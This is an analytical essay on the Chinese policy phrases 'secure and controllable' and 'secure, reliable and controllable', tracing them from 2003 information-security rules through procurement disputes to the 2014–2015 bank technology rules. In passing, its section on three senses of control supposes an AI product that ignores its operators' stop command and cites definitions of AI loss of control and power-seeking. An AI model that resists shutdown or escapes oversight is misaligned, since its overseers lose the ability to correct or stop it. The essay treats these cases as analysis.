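# "Secure and Controllable" Technology in Chinese AI Policy and Its Roots in IT Indigenization

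## What "secure and controllable" means and the three things it can refer to

"Secure and controllable" (安全可控) is a phrase from Chinese technology policy. It became prominent in 2014, when regulators applied it to the servers, software and network equipment that banks and government offices buy. It described products that users could rely on without giving the supplier power over them. Since 2018, Chinese leaders have used a similar phrase, calling for AI that is "secure, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, used this wording at Politburo meetings on AI in October 2018 and in 2025.

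Both phrases contain the word 可控, "controllable", but it may not mean the same thing in each. A bank buying a server worries that the vendor has kept a way to access it or will one day stop sending updates. An advanced AI system might raise neither concern and still do things that its operators did not intend and cannot stop. A foreign government that reads "controllable AI" in a Chinese speech therefore has to decide whether Beijing is worried about AI escaping human control, dependence on American chips, or something else. Its answer determines whether it sees a possible partner in AI safety or a rival's industrial policy.

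The Chinese wording only partly supports the common view among commentators that the older phrase, "secure and controllable", was a euphemism for "not foreign".

### The Chinese words and their English translations

English has two nouns, "safety" and "security", for the Chinese 安全. "Safety" usually concerns accidents and harm from the thing itself, while "security" implies an adversary. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, notes that 安全 carries both meanings in China and is used in the Chinese for "national security", "cybersecurity" and "AI safety". In a note to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 Politburo meeting, Graham Webster, the project's editor-in-chief, writes that the "safe" in Xi's formula could also be "secure", the word the translators chose in 2018. The title of an engineering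 paper by Wu, Zou and colleagues, *Cyber Resilience Enabled by Endogenous Security and Safety* (2023), uses both English nouns for a single 安全 in the Chinese.

Official English translations have also changed. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, noted that the English text from a major party meeting in July 2024 called for oversight of AI "safety", where the English versions of some earlier documents used "security". Someone who reads only the English might think the topic had changed.

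The Chinese word 安全 has a broader meaning than either "safety" or "security". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and generative AI, ties cybersecurity to the security of the political system and of ideology in a 2023 text, published in English by CSIS as *General Secretary Xi Jinping’s Introduction to Important Ideology Regarding China*. Creemers, in *The Chinese Conception of Cybersecurity*, argues partly on these grounds that the Chinese concept differs from the Western one. In this broad sense, an AI system can fail to be 安全 because of the political or ideological content of an essay it writes.

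可靠, "reliable", is the easiest of these terms to translate. 可控 literally means "can be controlled", with no indication of who does the controlling or what they fear, and translators have no agreed English for it in longer phrases. A national standard for computer hardware and software has 安全可控 in its Chinese title, which simply places the words for "secure" and "controllable" side by side. Its English title, *Controllability evaluation index for security of information technology products* (2018), makes control a means to security. A Chinese working paper on autonomous weapons uses "secure, reliable, manageable" as the English for 安全、可靠、可控, though "manageable" is much weaker than "controllable".

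In June 2019, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for AI, and English versions of their wording differ. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) has "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", while the version that the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) carried has "safety, reliability and controllability". The state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*, had "secure, controllable and reliable". The Chinese wording also varies. In the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则*, the Chinese original of the principles, the announcement puts "controllable" before "reliable" and the preamble puts it after. The heading of the fifth principle omits "reliable", which leaves 安全可控, the exact phrase of the procurement rules. Readers therefore can't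 assume that a Chinese text with two adjectives uses the phrase as it applies to bank servers and one with three uses it as it applies to AI. They have to judge from the surrounding sentences.

自主 is the word that most often misleads, because it means roughly "being one's own master" and the master may be a country or a machine. In the phrase 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), it clearly means independence from problematic foreign dependencies or interference, according to Webster's note. *Independent and Controllable Industrial Internet for Intelligent Manufacturing* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it that way when it links the phrase to 卡脖子 ("throat-gripping") technologies, meaning those that foreigners can withhold. But 自主 is also the ordinary engineering word for "autonomous". *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), a glossary from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS)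 at Tsinghua University, uses 自主控制 to describe a machine deciding and acting without human intervention. *Review of autonomous and controllable analysis and evaluation methods* (Xia and Yu, 2021) calls "autonomous control" the cornerstone of information security. This appears to be a translation of 自主可控, but an English reader could easily think it refers to machine autonomy.

The remaining term, 可信, "trustworthy", is also applied to both network products and AI. The Cybersecurity Law uses 安全可信, "secure and trustworthy", for network products that the state wants people to use. In 2021, the committee behind the 2019 principles followed them with ethical norms that apply the word to AI. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) lists 可控可信, "controllable and trustworthy", as one of six basic requirements.

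Independence from foreigners is part of the meaning of 自主可控 but not of the literal meaning of 安全可控, though buyers may often have read 安全可控 as "not foreign". Some Chinese specialists treated AI's 安全 and technological independence as two goals. Liu, Yang and Gao (2021) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* within a research project whose title joins 安全 and 自主可控 with an "and", though a project title is thin evidence. One of the three, Gao Wen, had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. In the text that CSIS translated, Xi wants equal weight for 安全可控 and open innovation, and the CAC's commentary rejects the idea of keeping security behind closed doors. Both are hard to reconcile with reading 安全可控 as a plain ban on foreign goods. But people ask for equal weight when two goals conflict, so Xi's sentence also suggests that officials knew "secure and controllable" could encourage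 closure.

### Three senses of control

The term 可控 ("controllable") does not specify a controller or a threat, so readers can interpret it in practice by asking who should hold control, over what, and against whom.

In the supply-chain sense, "secure and controllable" means that the user of a product, such as a bank or a ministry, controls its own data and equipment and remains free to choose what it buys. The threat is the supplier, which might take data without permission, operate the product remotely, or exploit the customer's dependence by interrupting supply, according to the Standardization Administration of China's 2018 standard for hardware and software. In practice, the supplier in such rules is usually foreign, but the definition doesn't mention nationality.

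In the system sense, "controllable" means that human operators control an AI system's behaviour, and the threat is the system itself. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the English edition of the Tsinghua glossary, equates controllability with "human control", meaning that people can direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate what the system does. The glossary is academic, but its compilers cite foreign ministry position papers and a standardization guide for this entry, so it is a fair guide to official usage. The older procurement phrase can carry this sense too. New America's *Translation* (2019) of a draft pledge by China's main AI industry alliance has an article headed 安全可控, which says that humans must be able to supervise a system and promptly take over from it, and does not address suppliers. The same idea appears outside China in ISO/IEC's *Controllability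 of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international specification that covers observing a system's state and transferring control of it.

The opposite of control in this sense is 失控, "loss of control". CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. It proposes that loss of control means either that the system fails to pursue the objectives people intended or that people can no longer effectively oversee it and intervene. One can happen without the other, since a system with the wrong objective may still have a working off switch.

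In the content sense, the party-state controls what a model may write or depict, acting through the companies that run AI services. The threat is forbidden speech, whether it comes from a curious user, a careless company or an accident of the training data. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), an official standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. One set of sample test questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats Taiwan's democratization as a matter of "undermining national unity". China Media Project presents this as evidence about the meaning of 安全. Content control is usually discussed under that term, so a search for 可控 alone would miss most of it. However, the CISS entry on loss of control does use the word in the content sense, in a passage taken from the national AI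 safety framework about guardrails that secure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". The same entry also covers the danger of AI competing with humanity for power, so it includes both the content sense and the system sense.

The same entry also uses "loss of control" in a way that fits none of the three senses very well. It applies the phrase to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where the danger is a terrorist using a model that follows instructions. The model is working, the supplier is not at fault, and the forbidden output has little to do with politics. This use is closest to the content sense, because the remedy is to restrict what the model will reveal.

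Three invented products make the distinctions easier to apply.

Three hypothetical products each fail a different sense of "secure and controllable." Product A is a Chinese model on Chinese chips that foreigners cannot interfere with and that follows Chinese content rules, but it keeps running when its operators tell it to stop. Product B is a foreign model that obeys every command and follows Chinese content rules, but its maker can cut off the service at any time. Product C is a Chinese model on Chinese chips that stops when told to, but it breaks Chinese content rules by writing a sympathetic history of Taiwan's democratization for anyone who asks.

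| Invented product | Supply-chain sense | System sense | Content sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Chinese, ignores a stop command | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| B: foreign, obeys, but its maker can cut it off | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| C: Chinese, obeys, but produces forbidden political content | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Product C fails in the content sense alone only if it does what its developers and users want and the state objects. If its developers had trained it to refuse such requests and it answered anyway, it would also fail in the system sense.

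Product B can also help test the "not foreign" reading. Suppose a Chinese company owned B and had the same power to cut off customers. An official who reads "controllable" as "Chinese" would now accept B, but one who applies the 2018 definition would still reject it, because customers would be just as dependent on the supplier.

### Who issues the texts, and how much force they have

The word "controllable" appears in documents with very different levels of authority. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) describes Chinese AI policy as layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary measures.

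The national legislature passes laws, and some of their articles place no obligations on companies. For example, legislators added an article on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. In it, the state promises to support research and improve ethics guidelines and risk monitoring. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article is in a chapter that outlines general actions by the state.

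Ministries and regulators such as the CAC write the binding rules, often to add detail to a law. For example, the Cybersecurity Law requires a security review when operators of key infrastructure buy products that may affect national security. *China Publishes Draft Measures* (2017), a note by the law firm Hunton, describes the rules the CAC then drafted for conducting these reviews. AI has such rules too. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a draft regulation on ethics reviews for AI developers. The government issued the final trial version in April 2026.

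National standards set out technical detail. Those prefixed GB are mandatory, while those prefixed GB/T are recommended, and firms may in principle ignore them. The national committee TC260 writes the cybersecurity standards, including many for AI. A recommended standard can still bind firms in practice when a regulator relies on it. China Media Project stresses that companies must file a model with the CAC before they can legally launch it, and that the model must meet the CAC's standards. CSET's translators are less sure how far the stricter parts of one such standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, can be enforced, given the fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese firms release models. Both may be right, because a regulator can test a finished model with questions far more easily than it can inspect how a company cleaned its training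 data.

Principles, ethical norms and industry pledges have even less force. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the norms give people the right to terminate an AI system at any time but don't mention enforcement or punishment.

Xi's remarks to the Politburo have no legal force, but they come from the top of the system that writes all the other texts. At a Politburo study session, the leaders hear an expert lecture and Xi then states priorities. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) cites the scholar Yiyi Lu on the other purposes of these sessions, which include sending signals to lower officials and building consensus among leaders. The fullest public account is a summary by Xinhua, and the official English coverage is usually much shorter. Xinhua's editors choose what to paraphrase and what to leave out, so a word that appears in the summary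 is good evidence of an official priority, but a missing word is weak evidence about what the leaders discussed.

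## Early rules that tied information security to Chinese ownership, 2003–2013

The earliest documented official uses of "secure and controllable" and "independent and controllable" are in a set of opinions on information security from September 2003, more than a decade before the bank rules that made the first phrase known abroad. The opinions came from the State Informatization Leading Group, the committee of top leaders that oversaw the computerisation of government and the economy. DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Strengthening Information Security Protection Work* (2003) has the Chinese text and a translation. The opinions called for research into 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") technology for imported IT products. They also said that basic networks and important systems should gradually come to rely mainly on 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") equipment. The next sentence told state-funded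 IT projects to buy 国产 ("domestically made") software, equipment and services under the Government Procurement Law.

The drafters therefore had a plain word for "Chinese-made" and used it when that was what they meant. "Secure and controllable" can't have meant "not foreign" in this document, because the sentence is about foreign products that China would go on using. But the sentence implies that an imported product needs extra work before a Chinese user can trust it, and a purchasing office could easily have concluded that buying Chinese was less trouble.

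Concerns about industry were also present from the start. The opinions list China's lag in key technologies and its industry's lack of core competitiveness among the country's security problems.

### Indigenous innovation in the plans of 2006

In early 2006 China began a fifteen-year plan for science and technology. *China’s 15-year science and technology plan* (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006) describes its central commitment as "indigenous innovation" (自主创新), aimed at leapfrogging into leading positions in new science-based industries. The plan, the State Council's *国家中长期科学和技术发展规划纲要（2006━2020年）*, defines the term to include improving on imported technology as well as inventing from scratch. It warns that real core technology cannot be bought in fields vital to the economy and national security. It sets a target of cutting dependence on foreign technology below 30 percent by 2020 and promises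 that the government will be the first buyer of important high-tech products that domestic firms have developed with their own intellectual property.

The plan does not use the term 自主可控. It uses 可控 ("controllable") once in connection with information security, in a list of basic-research topics, and otherwise only to describe synthesizing molecules and preparing nanomaterials. Indigenous innovation was thus a separate policy with its own vocabulary, and its planners did not need the word "controllable" to justify buying Chinese products.

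Two months later, both vocabularies appeared in the *2006-2020 National Informatization Development Strategy* (2006), which the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued on 19 March and DigiChina has translated. The strategy uses "independent and controllable" (自主可控) as a term of industrial policy. In the Chinese text, the phrase describes "key equipment" in an action plan for indigenous innovation, alongside processor chips and system software. The chapter on security calls for research into finding vulnerabilities and back doors in IT products, but does not use the phrase.

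### The graded-protection measures of 2007

The 2003 opinions had also ordered a system of graded protection so that the state could concentrate on the most important computer systems. Four bodies, led by the Ministry of Public Security, issued trial rules for it in January 2006. DigiChina's *Information Security Multi-Level Protection Management Rules (Trial)* (2006) shows that these rules already had five grades but set no conditions on who made the products. Operators only had to use products that met state rules and suited their system's grade.

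The same four bodies replaced it on 22 June 2007 with the measures known by their document number, 公通字[2007]43号. DigiChina's *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007) is an English translation. A system's grade depends on how much harm would follow if someone damaged it.

| Grade | Harm that damage to the system would cause | State oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to the rights and interests of citizens and organisations only | None beyond general rules and standards |
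| 2 | Serious harm to those rights and interests, or some harm to social order or the public interest | Guidance |
| 3 | Serious harm to social order or the public interest, or some harm to national security | Supervision, with a police inspection at least once a year |
| 4 | Especially serious harm to social order or the public interest, or serious harm to national security | Compulsory supervision, with a police inspection at least every six months |
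| 5 | Especially serious harm to national security | Inspection by a department that the state designates |

Operators graded their own systems, although those planning a grade of four or five had to consult a national expert committee. In a 2007 notice, the same four bodies told operators to grade their systems between July and October of that year. The notice covered telecoms, broadcasting, banks, railways, customs, power, insurance, education and many other sectors. Any harm to national security put a system in grade three, so much ordinary commercial computing could fall under the stricter rules.

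From grade three upwards, Article 21 required operators to choose information security products that met six conditions:

1. Chinese citizens, Chinese legal persons or the state have invested in the maker, or the state controls it, and the maker is an independent legal person in China.
2. The core technology and key components have Chinese intellectual property of their own (自主知识产权).
3. The maker and its main business and technical staff have no criminal record.
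4. The maker declares that it has not deliberately left or installed vulnerabilities, back doors or Trojans.
5. The product poses no danger to national security, social order or the public interest.
6. The product has a certificate from the national certification body, if it belongs to a category that needs one.

The measures therefore tied security to Chinese ownership and Chinese technology, although their Chinese text never uses the word 可控 ("controllable"). Tracing the policy only through its later slogan, "secure and controllable," would miss these measures, which are its clearest early rule.

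The ownership condition set no minimum Chinese shareholding, which left room to argue that a joint venture qualified. It also applied only to "information security products", a term the measures don't define but which would ordinarily cover products such as firewalls and antivirus software. For IT products in general, Article 11 kept the undemanding language of the trial version. A bank could apparently run a grade-three system on American servers and an American database, as long as its firewall was Chinese.

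Other articles were stricter. Systems that held state secrets were in principle to use domestic security products. Operators had to buy state-approved encryption products and could not use foreign ones or any developed without permission. The ban on products developed without permission would also have applied to a Chinese firm that wrote its own encryption software without permission. The penalties were comparatively mild. An operator that chose the wrong products was ordered to correct the problem, then received a warning and was reported to its superiors, with tougher action under other laws if serious harm resulted.

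### The dispute over procurement catalogues

Foreign companies fought hardest over a different set of rules, which favored indigenous innovation products in government purchasing. The Ministry of Finance issued three such measures in 2007. In November 2009 the science ministry, the planning commission and the finance ministry moved to create a national list of these products through a notice known as Circular 618.

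The official application guide, *国家自主创新产品申报说明* (2009), required the applicant to own the product's intellectual property in China, or to have acquired ownership or a right of use from a Chinese firm, institution or citizen. Nobody abroad could be able to restrict how the applicant used or further developed that property. The applicant also had to own the product's trademark, which had to have been first registered in China. The product had to have good market prospects or be able to replace imports. The finance ministry would then use the list to draw up a procurement catalogue, and products in the catalogue would receive favourable treatment.

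None of the conditions concerned back doors or espionage. The six eligible fields included firewalls, antivirus software and encryption machines for banks, but also solar water heaters and welding equipment, which a government worried about foreign surveillance would have little reason to include.

Objections came quickly. The law firm Orrick, in *"Indigenous Innovation Products Accreditation Program" Excludes Foreign Firms from Chinese Government Procurement* (2010), reported that 34 industry associations with members in North America, Europe and Asia wrote to the Chinese government on 10 December 2009. In January 2010, 19 American business groups complained to Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, and other senior US officials. The US government also protested, and according to a leaked diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson answered that the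 policies complied with World Trade Organization rules and treated domestic and foreign-invested companies equally. But the US-China Business Council's *Domestic Innovation and Procurement* counted 523 products in Shanghai's local catalogue, only two of them from foreign-invested firms, both joint ventures.

According to another leaked cable, WikiLeaks' *cable 10BEIJING360*, Chinese officials also told American diplomats that accreditation had nothing to do with the finance ministry's procurement framework. This defence was weak because the application guide made the accreditation catalogue the basis of the procurement catalogue, even though the two were separate documents. The officials did concede that Circular 618 would apply only to 2009 and that they would ease the trademark rule. The law firm Perkins Coie noted in *Chinese Government Issues Draft Notice Regarding 2010 National* (2010)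 that a new draft in 2010 then met some of the foreign firms' concerns.

The larger retreat came in 2011. The US-China Business Council's *Status Report* (2014) traces it to President Hu Jintao's promise in January to separate innovation policy from government procurement. In June the finance ministry and other agencies announced that they were cancelling the three measures of 2007. The law firm Mayer Brown (2011) said this was the second policy China had revoked in a month under pressure from trading partners, after its wind-power subsidies. On 17 November the State Council gave local governments until 1 December to stop applying any rule that linked innovation to procurement.

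Local practice changed less. By May 2014, 12 provinces had still published nothing to carry out the promise, and the US-China Business Council had found seven new local rules that made the forbidden link. In the council's 2012 survey, 85 percent of member companies said their chances of selling to Chinese government bodies had not improved. The central government also kept pursuing indigenous innovation, and a State Council plan of January 2013 was devoted to building the country's capacity for it.

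China withdrew other rules but not the graded-protection measures. Security could therefore still serve as a justification after 2011, which gave Chinese officials who wanted to favour domestic suppliers a practical reason to cite it.

### The State Council's opinions of 2012

On 28 June 2012, the State Council adopted new opinions on IT development and information security, *关于大力推进信息化发展和切实保障信息安全的若干意见* (2012), which it published in July. The opinions describe China's core technology as controlled by others (核心技术受制于人), which they treat as a problem. One of their goals is to make the country's IT equipment markedly more "secure and controllable".

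The phrase was now used more broadly than in 2003, covering IT equipment in general, including the servers and databases that Article 21 had not covered. It also described something that comes in degrees, which nationality normally does not. The opinions contain no ownership test and do not use 自主可控, though they support China's own 3G mobile standard because it has indigenous intellectual property. They require data centres and cloud services for government offices to be located in China, which a foreign company could in principle arrange. They do not define "secure and controllable", so the regulators who later applied the phrase had to supply their own definitions.

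The State Council also used 可控 ("controllable") in another passage, on merging the telecoms, broadcasting and internet networks. It called for a "manageable and controllable" system to protect network information and cultural security, where "controllable" referred to what people would read and watch. Chinese officials were thus using the term for both equipment and content several years before they applied it to AI.

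### Security or industrial policy

Many foreign companies regarded the security rules as disguised protectionism, and the chronology partly supports their view. The trial rules of January 2006 set no conditions on ownership or intellectual property. The leadership then made indigenous innovation a national priority, and the final measures, issued 17 months after the trial rules, set conditions on both.

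The intellectual-property condition is the hardest to explain as a security measure. A firewall can have a back door or other security flaws even if a Chinese firm owns every patent on it. The best security argument for the condition is that a maker that depends on a foreign licence may lose the right to repair or update its product. The 2009 guide stated this concern about foreign restrictions, but its programme was not limited to security products and covered goods such as water heaters.

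Much of the rest of the 2007 measures makes more sense as security policy. The conditions applied only where damage would be serious, and a policy meant only to win sales for Chinese firms would have had no reason to exempt the first two grades. The firms that tested grade-three systems could employ only Chinese citizens, and the measures excluded firms from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. These rules did little for Chinese manufacturers but limited who could learn about the systems' weaknesses. The encryption rule restricted Chinese developers too. Even the ownership condition has a security rationale. A dishonest maker would sign the no-back-door declaration as readily as an honest one, so a state that could not inspect every product might well prefer makers that its own police could reach.

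On this evidence, the graded-protection measures were mainly about security, with an industrial-policy element that is clearest in the second condition, while the procurement catalogues were almost entirely industrial policy. Chinese officials probably saw no conflict between the two aims. The drafters of 2003 had put both under one heading and treated a weak domestic industry as a security problem in itself. The phrase "secure and controllable" was already eight years old when the indigenous innovation rules ended, so China did not invent it to replace them, though officials may have found it more useful afterwards.

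### What the Snowden disclosures changed

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described how the agency obtained data from large American internet companies. Snowden also told the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, that the NSA had broken into computers in Hong Kong and mainland China. Another document, published in 2014, described NSA staff intercepting routers and servers on their way to foreign customers, installing surveillance devices and sending the packages on.

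Chinese concern about back doors predated the Snowden disclosures of 2013. Planners had called for research into back doors in 2006, and the 2007 measures required suppliers to state that their products had none. Until 2013, however, foreign companies could reply that the danger was hypothetical and that the real motive was protectionism. After the disclosures, Chinese officials could present foreign equipment as a demonstrated risk and cite the American government's own documents.

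The details also exposed a gap in the 2007 approach, because a router's maker could truthfully declare that it had installed no back door even if the NSA had tampered with the router in transit. Article 21 also did not cover the products involved, which were ordinary network equipment and servers. Both points were arguments for wider rules and shorter, domestic supply chains. But Chinese ownership did not guarantee security either. Other Snowden documents, which the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in March 2014, described the NSA getting into the servers of Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment.

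It is hard to establish how much of the later policy was due to Snowden's disclosures, because the plans for independence came first. *大数据安全与自主可控* (Chen, Wang et al., 2015), submitted in August 2014, lists the low degree to which China's information infrastructure was "independent and controllable" (自主可控) among the problems facing big data. The complaint was not new, since the leadership had wanted mainly "independent and controllable" equipment since 2003. The disclosures probably affected the pace and reach of the policy more than its direction. By the end of 2014 the bank regulator had set a target of 75 percent for "secure and controllable" technology, and it applied the phrase to the general-purpose equipment that the 2007 conditions had not covered.

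## The bank technology rules of 2014 and 2015

The 75 percent target comes from Circular 39, which the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) issued on 3 September 2014 with the planning commission, the science ministry and the industry ministry. On 26 December, the CBRC and the industry ministry issued Circular 317, which specified what "secure and controllable" required of each type of product and how much of it banks should use in 2015. The industry ministry had used the same phrase in guidance for telecoms and internet companies two days before Circular 39, but the bank rules were far more detailed. In *International IT Companies Face Continuing Headwinds In China* (2015), the law firm Morrison & Foerster expected regulators in other sectors to learn from how the bank rules worked.

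Outsiders had trouble obtaining Circular 317 because the regulator had not published it, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Lawyers disagreed about its date, which Schaub, a partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, gave as 20 January 2015. Much of what foreigners know about the document therefore comes from law firms, consultants and trade associations with clients to advise or interests to defend.

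### What a bank had to control

The State Council had left "secure and controllable" undefined in 2012. Circular 39 defined secure and controllable IT as IT that can meet the banking industry's information security needs and whose technology, outsourcing and supply-chain risks are controllable (可控). The accounting firm KPMG reproduces this definition in the Chinese edition of its briefing on the rules. The definition is partly circular because it repeats the word "controllable", so its meaning depends on the three risks.

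Technology risk covers weaknesses in the equipment and mistakes people make in running it. As Chen, Han and Zhang, also of King & Wood Mallesons, explain the rule, a bank must not lose its ability to identify, monitor and control these risks because of a product it uses. The vendor has to give the bank enough knowledge, skills and tools to do so. If a bank's database keeps crashing and only the vendor can find out why, the bank has a technology risk problem even if nobody has attacked it.

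Outsourcing risk arises when a bank hands work to a contractor. The bank may lose the technical ability to do the work itself, its business may stop if the contractor fails, and customers' information may leak.

Supply-chain risk is the danger that a bank's systems will eventually stop working because it can no longer get repairs, support or upgrades. The bank may lose access to these because of a break in supply or a restriction on intellectual property. Both an American export ban and the bankruptcy of a small software company in Shenzhen would fit this description.

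The definition concerns control in the supply-chain sense and doesn't mention nationality. Circular 39 had a related goal of reducing the risk of concentrating key facilities and services in too few places or hands, and that goal doesn't mention nationality either. A Chinese supplier with a monopoly would also be a problem under it.

### The targets and how to read them

Circular 39 set two numerical requirements, which KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015) lists in English. From 2015, each bank had to raise its use of secure and controllable IT by at least 15 percent a year, reaching at least 75 percent in 2019. Each bank also had to spend at least 5 percent of its annual IT budget on research into such systems.

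"15 percent a year" can mean adding 15 percentage points to the share each year, or making the share 15 percent larger than it was the year before. A hypothetical bank, for example, might have 10,000 pieces of hardware and software, none of which qualified at the end of 2014.

| Year | Share if the bank adds 15 points a year | Qualifying items out of 10,000 | Share if it starts at 15 percent and then grows by 15 percent a year |
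|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 15% | 1,500 | 15% |
| 2016 | 30% | 3,000 | 17% |
| 2017 | 45% | 4,500 | 20% |
| 2018 | 60% | 6,000 | 23% |
| 2019 | 75% | 7,500 | 26% |

The drafters almost certainly meant percentage points, because only the first reading reaches 75 percent, and it does so exactly. Morrison & Foerster give the same start and end points, 15 percent in 2015 and at least 75 percent in 2019. A bank that began at 40 percent would pass the target in 2017 at this pace. Even then, according to Chen and colleagues, the share in any category of equipment that had already reached 75 percent should in principle keep rising.

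King & Wood Mallesons' banking team read the share as covering everything a bank used, not only what it bought that year, which makes the target harder to meet than it looks. If the hypothetical bank replaces 2,000 items a year, three quarters of its purchases have to qualify from the start. If it keeps its equipment for seven years, it replaces only about 1,430 items a year and will miss the target even if every purchase qualifies, unless it scraps machines that still work. With an IT budget of 1 billion yuan, it also has to set aside 50 million yuan a year for research.

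The trade-law scholar Chen Li-ling points out in *試析中國銀行業資訊技術規範可能引發的貿易問題* (2015), a study published at Taiwan's National Chengchi University, that the rules also did not explain how to calculate the share. If it was measured by number of items, a bank could reach 75 percent with printers, routers and desktop computers and leave its mainframe alone, which it probably could not do if the share was measured by value. The CBRC later asked banks for the total number of their devices, a hint that it was counting items.

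### The product catalogue

An annex to Circular 317 sorted bank technology into 10 categories and 68 subcategories. Morrison & Foerster counted about 50 subcategories of hardware, from mainframes to cash machines and printers, 12 of software, and 6 of services such as consulting. For each subcategory, the annex listed the conditions a product had to meet, a minimum rate of use for 2015, any research the bank had to do, and the method of evaluation.

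The rates were 100 percent for all security equipment and most types of computer hardware, but only 5, 10 or 15 percent for specialised banking software, depending on the kind of bank. For 2015 they mainly applied to new equipment, according to KPMG's Chinese edition, so a 100 percent rate for a type of server did not oblige a bank to replace the ones it had. The draft concentrated at first on products where Chinese suppliers were already strong, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post (2015). This made the rules less disruptive in their first year, but it also meant that the highest quotas fell where Chinese firms were best placed to win the orders.

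Foreign vendors objected most to the demand for source code, the human-readable text of a program. Makers of every type of software in the catalogue, and of many types of hardware with built-in software, had to file it with the CBRC's technology department. This served a security purpose, because an inspector with the source code has a better chance of finding a back door, and another engineer could in principle repair the program if its maker disappeared. But vendors regard source code as their most valuable secret, and Schaub added that American export controls might forbid some of them to share it. A vendor could also undermine the protection by filing one version of a program and installing another.

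The intellectual property condition required the built-in software, and sometimes the chips, of almost all network, storage and security hardware to be under "indigenous" intellectual property rights (自主知识产权), a phrase also used in the graded-protection measures of 2007. The annex defined the phrase loosely. In the definition Chen Li-ling quotes, a Chinese citizen or organisation must either own the rights and exercise them independently or hold long-term rights to use the technology and develop it further without restriction. A foreign company could therefore keep its patents if it licensed them to a Chinese partner on those terms. This security rule applied much the same test as the 2009 guide for indigenous innovation products.

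Suppliers of nearly every type of hardware and software also needed a research and service centre in China. Any trusted computing module in a computer, a chip that stores encryption keys and checks whether anyone has altered the software, needed certification from the Chinese authorities. In practice this excluded the international standard for such chips in favour of the Chinese one. Morrison & Foerster expected some foreign vendors to create separate products for China that would increasingly differ from the versions sold elsewhere.

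The widely repeated allegation that vendors would have to build back doors into their hardware and software is harder to support. The law firm Bryan Cave made it in *PRC Government Issues New Cybersecurity Regulations* (2015), but Morrison & Foerster's much longer account of the catalogue lists no such condition. Some of the alarm about back doors may have come from a draft anti-terrorism law from the same months, which would have made telecoms and internet companies install technical interfaces for the authorities.

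### Mainframes and closed software

The rules were hardest to apply to mainframes, the banks' most important machines. Large Chinese banks, like large banks elsewhere, ran their core accounts on mainframes, each a single, very powerful computer that processes huge numbers of transactions and almost never stops. Chinese engineers called the usual combination of IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage "IOE".

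These products clearly failed the definition. Their makers did not share the source code of the operating system, the database or the software connecting them, so a bank's engineers could not easily diagnose a fault, let alone fix one. The bank also could not change suppliers without rewriting programs it had built up over decades. But the mainframes were reliable, and in 2015 Chinese suppliers had little that could replace them.

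The regulators postponed the problem. Banks were to start buying qualifying network devices, storage and smaller servers in 2015. For mainframes, databases and operating systems, KPMG reports, they were mostly to do research. The eventual aim was to replace each large closed machine with a cluster of ordinary servers built on x86 processors and running open-source software. That would end the dependence on one maker's closed system, although the leading makers of x86 processors, Intel and AMD, are both American. The aim makes sense if planners wanted banks to be able to inspect their systems and change suppliers, but not if they simply wanted to remove foreign technology.

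### Reporting the makers' nationality

In early 2015 the CBRC sent banks another notice, Circular 100, asking them to assess themselves against the catalogue. Each bank had to report how many IT devices it had, who made them and which country the makers came from. KPMG's Chinese edition shows that this meant the manufacturer's nationality (厂商国别), so an American company's server counted as American even if a factory in China had assembled it.

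There is a reasonable security argument for collecting this information. The CBRC could not estimate how a foreign embargo would affect Chinese banks without knowing how much of their equipment came from companies bound by it. But the notice also let the regulator compare banks by how much of their equipment was foreign, and the technology managers who filled in the form would have understood that.

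### Foreign protests and the February clarification

By early February 2015, eighteen business associations, led by the US Chamber of Commerce, had written to Xi Jinping and the party's leading group for cyberspace. They argued that protection against attackers depended on innovation, which needed open markets. European associations wrote to six members of the European Commission on 25 February. Their letter, BusinessEurope's *Chinese regulation regarding the deployment of ICT technology in the banking sector* (2015), described the rules as a possible "disguise to support local industry in China". They also complained that European banks would find it extremely costly or even impossible to convert their Chinese branches by the deadline.

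The US government raised the rules in World Trade Organization (WTO) committees in March. According to Chen Li-ling, the United States accepted China's right to improve network security but alleged that the rules treated imported products worse than Chinese ones and amounted to a local-content requirement. It also cited China's promise when it joined the WTO that state-owned companies would buy on commercial grounds alone. The European Union and Canada supported the United States in one of the committees. China replied that fast-changing technology and financial reform had created new risks for banks and that its measures followed international practice.

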